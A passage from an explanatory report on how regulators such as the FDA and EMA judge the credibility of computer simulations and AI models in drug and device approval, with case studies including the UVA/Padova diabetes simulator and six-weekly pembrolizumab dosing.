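Regulators can also tolerate more error when a model is used to choose a dose than when it replaces phase 3. Suppose the model predicts that the drug will lower blood pressure by 5 mmHg, and the drug is worth taking only if it lowers it by at least 3 mmHg. When the company tested the model on similar drugs, its predictions were right on average, but the errors had a standard deviation of 2 mmHg. The chance that the true reduction is below 3 mmHg is then about 16%. That may be acceptable for choosing a dose, because phase 3 will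 measure the effect. If regulators approved such drugs without phase 3, about one in six would not be worth taking. To reduce the chance to 2.5%, the standard deviation of the errors would have to be about 1 mmHg.

M15 contains no numbers of this kind. It also doesn't forbid a company from proposing to replace a pivotal trial, although American law would still require studies in people. The harder problem is validating the prediction, because the best independent data would come from a large group of patients who took 20 mg for a long time, and phase 3 would normally supply those data.

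A company would have a better case for replacing the second of two pivotal trials. US law already allows the FDA to approve a drug based on one adequate and well-controlled trial and confirmatory evidence. The model's influence might be medium, because the first trial would also support the decision. But the company would still have to validate the model on data from outside that trial.

### Devices and ASME V&V 40

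Device engineers used this approach first. According to a footnote, M15 adapted some of its concepts from V&V 40 (V&V stands for verification and validation), a voluntary standard for medical device models that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018.

V&V 40 also starts with the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk. It then divides the evaluation into 13 credibility factors, which cover things such as bugs in the code, numerical error, the accuracy of the inputs, the choice of test samples and how closely the tests resemble the intended use. The company decides how thorough to be on each factor, and should be more thorough when the model risk is greater. For example, it might compare the model with one physical sample, with several, or with enough for a statistical analysis.

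Suppose a stent comes in 20 sizes. A company could simulate all 20 to find the one under the greatest stress, then test that one in the laboratory. If the model identifies the wrong size, the company may never physically test the weakest stent. But the model would have more influence if the company skipped the laboratory and relied on the simulation to show that none of the stents will break. That use would require the model to agree more closely with physical tests, over a wider range of sizes and loads.

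The FDA's November 2023 guidance on device simulations builds on V&V 40 and accepts several kinds of evidence, including comparisons of a whole virtual population with a real one. Nexithon Technologies reports that the guidance covers physics-based and other mechanistic models and explicitly excludes standalone machine learning. The guidance can therefore cover only part of a hybrid product, such as adsilico's implant simulations, where it applies to the physics but not to the generative AI that creates the anatomy.

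This gap matters because an unrealistic artery can spoil the result as easily as a wrong equation. Under the exclusion, companies can still use machine learning, but they have no agreed list of tests for that part of the model and have to work out with the FDA what would be convincing. M15 covers machine learning and mentions overfitting as a problem to check for, but it applies only to drugs.

### The FDA's draft on AI in drug submissions

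In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support decisions about drugs. Under its seven steps, a company states the question, defines the context of use, assesses the model risk, plans how to test the model, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that use. If it isn't, the company can test it more rigorously, improve it, or rely on it less by adding other evidence. For example, a company whose virtual controls fell short could enrol a small group of real control patients.

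In one of the draft's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. An AI model's output determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for observation. The model risk is high because the decision is based on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone.

RAPS, a professional society for medical regulation specialists, reports that the Duke-Margolis health policy institute objected that the draft's examples concern risks to patients and that the draft contains too little about the risk of misleading regulators. This is a good objection for in-silico trials, because a flawed virtual control group can mislead a regulator without harming anyone in the trial. The biotechnology lobby group BIO asked how the draft fits with existing rules such as good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials.

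The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, when the FDA cited it in a request for public comments, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026). The FDA states there that it will apply the draft's considerations in the proposed pilot, so companies have to take the draft seriously even before there is a final version.

In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA agreed on ten joint principles for AI in drug development. These include defining a model's context of use clearly, testing the model in proportion to risk, and continuing to check it once it is in use. They may spare companies from preparing a different argument for each agency, but they are too general for judging whether a particular simulator is accurate enough.

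### Encouragement and acceptance

The Biotech Times' *Manchester-led team maps path for virtual patients in device regulation* (2026) reports that a consortium led by the University of Manchester published a framework in October for using simulated patients to support decisions about devices. British regulators could adopt the framework, but they are not bound by it. China encouraged the use of virtual patients in June 2026.

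Such encouragement may make companies more willing to invest in simulation, but it doesn't commit a regulator to accepting the results. The EMA's opinion on PROCOVA goes further, because it specifies a method and the trials in which companies may use it. The FDA's cancer centre has been more hesitant about virtual controls. Pink Sheet's *US FDA ‘Thinking Deeply’ On ‘Digital Twins’ As Placebo Control* reports that it was open to considering digital twins in place of patients on a placebo, but not ready to fully endorse them while the FDA was still working out its overall policy.

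### The FDA's plans for early trials

The FDA's proposed AI pilot would recruit companies that are running early-phase trials or about to start them. The April notice suggests that AI could help choose doses, monitor safety, recruit patients and decide whether a drug should move from phase 1 to phase 2. It does not propose replacing participants with virtual ones.

The pilot is part of a plan for "real-time" trials, in which the FDA sees important results as they come in. FDA officials hope this will shorten or remove the pauses between phases. AstraZeneca and Amgen are running the first two such trials, RAPS reports. The FDA planned to publish the selection criteria for the AI pilot in July 2026 and to choose the participants in August, although it also extended the comment period past the original deadline of 29 May.

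Much of the notice consists of questions about how to judge whether the pilot works. One is how to measure agreement between decisions made with AI and decisions made in the traditional way. Agreement would be reassuring but is a weak test, since both decisions could be wrong, and an AI tool that always agreed would add nothing. Another question is what to compare the AI-assisted trials with. The suggested options are past controls, trials without AI and simulation studies. Trials without AI would be the most convincing comparison, especially if the FDA randomly assigned companies to use AI or not. Using one simulation to judge whether another had helped would depend too much on the assumptions of both.

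RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that industry and academic groups commenting on the pilot asked for clearer aims, a governance structure and specific measures of success. Suggested measures included trial efficiency, the time between phases, decision quality and the validity of the AI system. Duke-Margolis urged the FDA to share what it learns through public workshops and meetings.

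Unlearn's *Our response to the FDA's pilot on AI in early-phase trials* (2026) proposes comparing each participant's results with those of a digital twin that doesn't get the drug. This comparison would supplement the planned analysis and would not replace a randomised control group. Several large gaps between predictions and results at the same clinic could reveal a problem with the data months before the trial ends. Unlearn also proposes using data from an early trial that is still running to simulate the next one.

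The second use seems safer, because staff can investigate a suspicious clinic to check whether the warning was right. The comparison with predictions is harder to rely on in a small trial. Even if the predicted average is exactly right, the average blood pressure of 30 patients taking the drug has a margin of error of about 5 mmHg, which is as large as the expected benefit. In an early trial without controls, the decision to continue could also depend mostly on the prediction. The prediction's influence would then be high by M15's definition, whatever the company calls it.

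The FDA has a second pilot with a similar aim, but it is not specifically about simulation. In the Expedited Investigational New Drug pilot, companies work with experienced research institutions to prepare their first tests in people, and submit the paperwork in stages. FDA (2026) describes the proposal, and the agency began accepting applications on 15 September 2026.

### SURPASS

On 30 September 2026 the US health department, HHS (2026), announced SURPASS, a programme for "simulation-augmented" trials from ARPA-H, a government agency that funds high-risk health research. Axios' *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (2026) reports that the chosen teams will receive funding and support for five years. Each team must include a drug company, and will probably include a firm that predicts drug outcomes by computer. The teams are to develop trials that need fewer patients and are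 not split into phases. They are also to analyse the data as it arrives and automate more of the work.

Daria Fedyukina, who manages the programme, told Axios that it could aim to cut the cost of clinical development tenfold and the time by half or more. A tenfold saving is far more than simulation has achieved so far. Prognostic scores, the best-established method, typically allow trials to be about 10% smaller. Merging phases and automating the work could save more, but those savings would not be evidence that the simulations are accurate.

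Fedyukina added that the FDA had helped to plan the programme, so "there won't be any surprises for regulators in this". Early involvement should help the teams collect the right evidence, but it doesn't mean the FDA has agreed to accept the results.

Doctors for America, an organisation of physicians and medical trainees, warns in *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026) that trials with fewer real patients could miss rare or delayed harms. The group objects that the public has not been told how the programme will validate its models or how much it will cost. It wants ARPA-H and the FDA to publish the validation criteria, require independent review and keep evidence from people as the basis for approval. It also fears that, without standards set in advance, politics could influence when a model may replace human data.

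Supporters of simulation should also want the criteria published first, for the same reason that developers should register their forecasts before a trial's results are known.

### Too vague or too demanding

The complaint that the rules are too vague is partly justified. Neither M15 nor V&V 40 specifies how accurate a model must be. M15 refers readers to training materials for an example of a completed assessment table, but those materials were still in development when the guideline came out. Two companies could both cite M15 and still rate the same use differently. For example, if a model has high influence on a decision with minor consequences, one company might rate the model risk high and the other low.

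However, a single threshold for all models would be worse. An error of 2 mmHg may be acceptable for choosing a dose but not for seeking approval, and the figure is irrelevant to a stent. A company can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on technical criteria with the regulator before it runs the model, as M15 recommends. This helps outsiders less because they usually can't see the agreed criteria. Regulators could help by publishing completed assessments from real submissions, with trade secrets removed.

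Doctors for America wants to exclude proprietary algorithms that nobody can analyse. M15 partly meets this demand. Regulators should be able to examine the data and code, but independent scientists have no such access.

Businesses tend to worry more about the burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a federation whose members include device makers, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly designed framework could discourage investment and delay useful products. The comments concern an FDA discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as an AI doctor, not simulated trials. But the paper proposes a similar way of judging risk, based on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

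The burden of validating a simulator seems reasonable for most companies. The requirements are lighter for low-risk uses, and a company that hopes to avoid a phase 3 trial costing hundreds of millions of dollars can afford to test its model properly. The burden is harder to justify for rare diseases. A small company may have records of only 60 patients and need all of them to build its model, which leaves none for an independent test. Under M15, the company could give the model less influence and rely more on other evidence, but with so few patients there may be little other evidence.

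## What regulators have accepted and where they have disagreed

Regulators accepted simulations in individual cases long before M15. Most of these simulations replaced an animal test, a bench test or a trial of a new dosing schedule, rather than the trials that show whether a product works.

### An artificial pancreas without animal tests

An artificial pancreas is a glucose sensor and an insulin pump connected by software that decides how much insulin to give. Researchers used to test such software on animals before trying it on people. In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua in place of the animal tests (Cobelli, 2022, *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*).

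The simulator contained 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. It also imitated the errors of three commercial glucose sensors and the way two pumps deliver insulin (Kovatchev, 2009, *In Silico Preclinical Trials*). The sensor errors matter because software that works well with perfect readings might give a dangerous dose when a reading is too high.

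UVA Health says the FDA allowed the first human tests of the insulin-control software based solely on simulations, which cut the research time from several years to six months. The human trials still went ahead, and in the first multinational study, 20 adults each spent two 22-hour periods under observation, one with the software controlling their insulin and one without. Control-IQ, a commercial system that grew out of the Virginia research, went through a six-month randomised trial with 168 people before the FDA authorised it in 2019.

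### A simulated heart cell

Some drugs block an ion channel in the heart called hERG. This can lengthen the QT interval, a measurement on an electrocardiogram, and occasionally triggers torsade de pointes, a potentially fatal heart rhythm. But hERG block is an imperfect predictor of torsade. Verapamil, for instance, blocks hERG but rarely causes torsade, because it also blocks calcium channels.

Under the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), which the FDA and its partners launched in 2013, laboratories measure how strongly a drug blocks each of several ion channels. Researchers then use these measurements in a model of a human heart cell to classify the drug's risk of causing torsade as low, intermediate or high. They developed the classification on 12 drugs with known risks and tested it independently on 16 others, but this left only a handful of test drugs in each category.

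International guidance from 2022 explains how to validate models that predict a drug's risk of torsade, and treats their results as one piece of evidence among several. Companies still record electrocardiograms in human trials. Such a model may be most useful for identifying safe drugs that a company would otherwise abandon because they block hERG. It predicts only torsade, so it can't rule out other heart risks.

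### Devices tested partly by simulation

An MRI scanner can heat a pacemaker's wires and burn the heart. The heating depends on the patient's size, their position in the scanner and the path of the wires, and a trial with a few hundred patients can cover only some of the combinations. So when Medtronic developed pacemakers that are safe to scan, it ran human trials and also simulated many more combinations in virtual bodies.

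Medtronic claims that simulation spared 256 people from testing the Micra pacemaker, but doctors still implanted it in 719 trial patients before the FDA approved it in 2016.

Other well-known device simulations were demonstrations. Regulators did not use VICTRE, for example, to decide any company's application. In another, researchers combined simulated and observed heart-lead fractures to make a small trial more informative.

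De and Lohani (2025), in *Regulatory Adoption of AI, ML, Computational Modeling & Simulation*, reviewed 72 studies of simulated device trials and their regulation. The main obstacles they list include rules that differ between countries and limited access to data. Companies rarely publish the modelling in their applications, so outsiders often must rely on the company's own account of how much testing the modelling replaced.

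### Parathyroid hormone

Regulators can also use a simulation to question a company's plans. NPS Pharmaceuticals asked the FDA to approve Natpara, a once-daily injection of parathyroid hormone for people whose own glands make too little. The hormone raises blood calcium and helps the kidneys retain calcium. In the company's trial, patients needed fewer calcium and vitamin D supplements but still lost too much calcium in their urine, which can damage the kidneys.

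FDA reviewers used a published systems model of calcium and bone to simulate a once-daily injection, and presented the results to an advisory committee in 2014. The simulations suggested that each injection wore off too soon, and that smaller, more frequent doses or a slow-release version would reduce calcium loss. In January 2015 the FDA approved the once-daily injection but required the company to run a trial of other dosing schedules.

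This was a fairly safe use of a model, because a wrong prediction would have led the company to run an unnecessary trial but would not have put an untested dose on the market. The prediction also looks plausible in hindsight. In 2024 the FDA approved palopegteriparatide, a long-acting relative of the hormone, and average calcium loss fell into the normal range in its main trial. However, it is a different molecule, so its success does not confirm the model's prediction for Natpara.

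### Pembrolizumab every six weeks

Regulators disagreed most clearly over pembrolizumab (Keytruda), a Merck antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. Patients were getting 200 mg every three weeks, and Merck wanted to offer 400 mg every six weeks, which would halve their hospital visits.

The average amount of drug in the blood should be the same on both schedules, but the level rises higher after each infusion and falls lower before the next. Under the simple one-volume model introduced earlier, the lowest level, once repeated doses have built up, is

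$$C_{\text{low}} = \frac{D}{V}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}, \qquad r = 2^{-\tau/22},$$

where $D$ is the dose, $V$ is the volume of distribution, $\tau$ is the number of days between doses and $r$ is the share of the drug left after $\tau$ days. EMA's *Assessment report* (2026) on a later version of the drug gives a volume of 6 litres and a half-life of 22 days.

| Schedule | Highest level | Lowest level |
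|---|---|---|
| 200 mg every 3 weeks | 69 mg per litre | 36 mg per litre |
| 400 mg every 6 weeks | 91 mg per litre | 24 mg per litre |

The regulators had to decide whether a dip of about a third in drug levels would let tumours grow. Merck simulated the new schedule with a more detailed model, based on data from 2,993 patients in five trials. The predicted levels were similar to those on the approved schedules and below those of the highest dose tested, 10 mg per kilogram every two weeks. Patients had done about equally well across at least a fivefold range of doses, so Merck argued that the new schedule would work as well. The simulation predicted only drug levels, and the evidence that those levels work against cancer came from real patients.

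The EMA accepted this argument. Its *Procedural steps taken and scientific information after authorisation* dates the favourable opinion to 28 February 2019 and the European Commission's approval to 28 March. Merck submitted no new clinical or animal studies. The decision applied only to patients taking pembrolizumab alone, and those combining it with other cancer drugs stayed on the three-week schedule.

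The FDA refused the same schedule less than a year later. Merck (2020) announced the refusal on 18 February and said that its applications relied on the modelling data that had supported the European approval. Neither the FDA nor Merck appears to have published the reasons.

The FDA had already accepted models as grounds for longer gaps between doses of two similar antibodies, nivolumab and atezolizumab, so it was evidently not opposed to such modelling in general. But those gaps were at most four weeks, and a longer gap gives the drug more time to fall to an ineffective level.

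Merck resubmitted its applications in April, citing the need to limit patients' exposure to COVID-19. By then it also had early results from a trial of the six-week schedule in melanoma, a skin cancer, in which 39% of the first 44 patients had responded to the drug (FDA, 2020). On 28 April the FDA granted accelerated approval, which allows a product onto the market while further evidence is still due.

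AACR's *Revising the Dosing of a Cancer Immunotherapeutic* (2020) reports that the FDA based its approval on these patient results, which a researcher had presented hours earlier. The FDA's notice gives the modelling as the basis and the patient results as support. Without the patient results, the FDA might have refused the schedule, but the pandemic had also made it more valuable to reduce hospital visits. The FDA approved the schedule more than five months before its deadline.

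The 95% interval for the response rate ran from 24% to 55%, so the 44 patients could rule out little more than a very large loss of efficacy. If 45% of patients respond on the old schedule, a randomised trial would need about 520 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a drop of 10 percentage points. Checking whether drug levels match a model's predictions takes far fewer patients.

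The FDA's decision was stricter than the EMA's in some respects but broader in scope. The FDA wanted, or at least received, more evidence, and it warned that continued approval might depend on a further trial. Its approval covered all adult uses of the drug, including combinations with other treatments, which the EMA's first decision had left out.

### What the later data showed

The fuller results supported the model. *Pembrolizumab 400 mg every 6 weeks as first-line therapy for advanced melanoma* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2024) reported that drug levels in 101 patients fell within the range the model had predicted. Once repeated doses had built up, the lowest level between doses was about 22% below that of patients taking 200 mg every three weeks, but about 4% above that of patients on an older schedule of 2 mg per kilogram every three weeks, which had worked well.

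The response rate was 50.5%, compared with 39% to 45% in earlier analyses of pembrolizumab alone in previously untreated advanced melanoma. Fewer of the 101 patients had the most advanced form of the disease (39%, against 64% to 72% in the earlier analyses), so the new schedule isn't necessarily better. The study had no comparison group, and several of the researchers work at Merck. Drug levels matched the predictions well and there was no sign of a loss of efficacy, but the study can't rule out a small one.

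*An assessment of extended pembrolizumab dosing in advanced non-small-cell lung cancer* also notes that most of the evidence for longer gaps between doses comes from studies of drug levels. The six-week infusion has since itself become the comparator in a randomised trial of 377 lung cancer patients, which Merck ran to support a version of pembrolizumab that nurses inject under the skin. The main outcome was again the level of the drug. FDA's *NDA/BLA Multi-disciplinary Review and Evaluation* of the injection recommended ordinary rather than accelerated approval for all the proposed uses except one.

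### A new use without a new trial

In May 2026 the EMA backed the injection for adolescents with melanoma or Hodgkin lymphoma, although Merck had no data from adolescents who had received it. Of the decisions described here, this is the closest to an approval based on simulation alone.

Merck simulated 1,000 adolescents and 2,000 adults by drawing repeatedly from the records of real patients. Overall, the simulated adolescents had drug levels about 30% higher than the simulated adults, but within the range that adults had tolerated at the highest tested dose. The EMA concluded that the injection should work as well in adolescents as in adults, partly because each of the two diseases is similar in both age groups.

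According to the assessment, the combined model "has not been validated with experimental evidence". The assessors checked it against data from adolescents who had received the infusion, and it predicted their drug levels adequately. That test could not show whether adolescents absorb the injection as adults do, but the assessors did not expect a difference because studies of other antibodies had found similar absorption in both groups. Even so, the report's section on uncertainties about the benefits reads "Not applicable", which seems too confident because the report discusses an uncertainty elsewhere.

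The model's influence on this decision was high, but the decision also drew on considerable human evidence. Adults had taken the injection in trials, and the EMA had already approved the infusion for adolescents with both diseases. In an earlier study of the infusion in 154 children and adolescents, half of those with Hodgkin lymphoma responded, although the EMA's figures imply that only 18 participants had the disease. The new application included no simulations of tumour shrinkage or patient survival.

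### What the simulations replaced

| Product | What simulation replaced | Human evidence that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial pancreas software | Animal tests | All the clinical trials |
| Drugs assessed with CiPA | No human trial; it adds to laboratory tests | Electrocardiograms from trials |
| Pacemakers | Some physical tests and trial participants | Trials of the device |
| Parathyroid hormone | Nothing | The company's trial, and a further trial that the FDA required |
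| Six-week pembrolizumab | A trial comparing the two schedules | Trials of other schedules; for the FDA, also 44 patients on the new one |
| Pembrolizumab injection for adolescents | A trial of the injection in adolescents | Trials of the injection in adults and of the infusion in both age groups |

Regulators have let device makers simulate physical quantities such as heat, and drug makers simulate how much of a known drug reaches the blood. Researchers can check both kinds of prediction by taking measurements in a fairly small number of people. The pembrolizumab simulations also stayed mostly within the range of drug levels that patients had already had. A simulated phase 3 trial of a new drug would have neither advantage, because researchers can check a predicted effect on survival only by following many patients, and no earlier patients have taken the drug. The EMA was similarly cautious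 about PROCOVA, since its opinion keeps the randomised control group.

None of these decisions was based on simulated efficacy alone. There may be other cases, since regulators make many small changes to approved drugs with little publicity. The EMA's list of changes to one drug, Keytruda, fills 55 pages.

Companies may also find it hard to predict how a regulator will respond. In a 2025 paper on in-silico trials, the consulting firm ZS reports a gap between what the leaders of regulatory agencies say about simulation and what their reviewers do. ZS sells advice to drug companies and gives no examples, but the pembrolizumab case shows that two agencies can reach opposite decisions on the same modelling.
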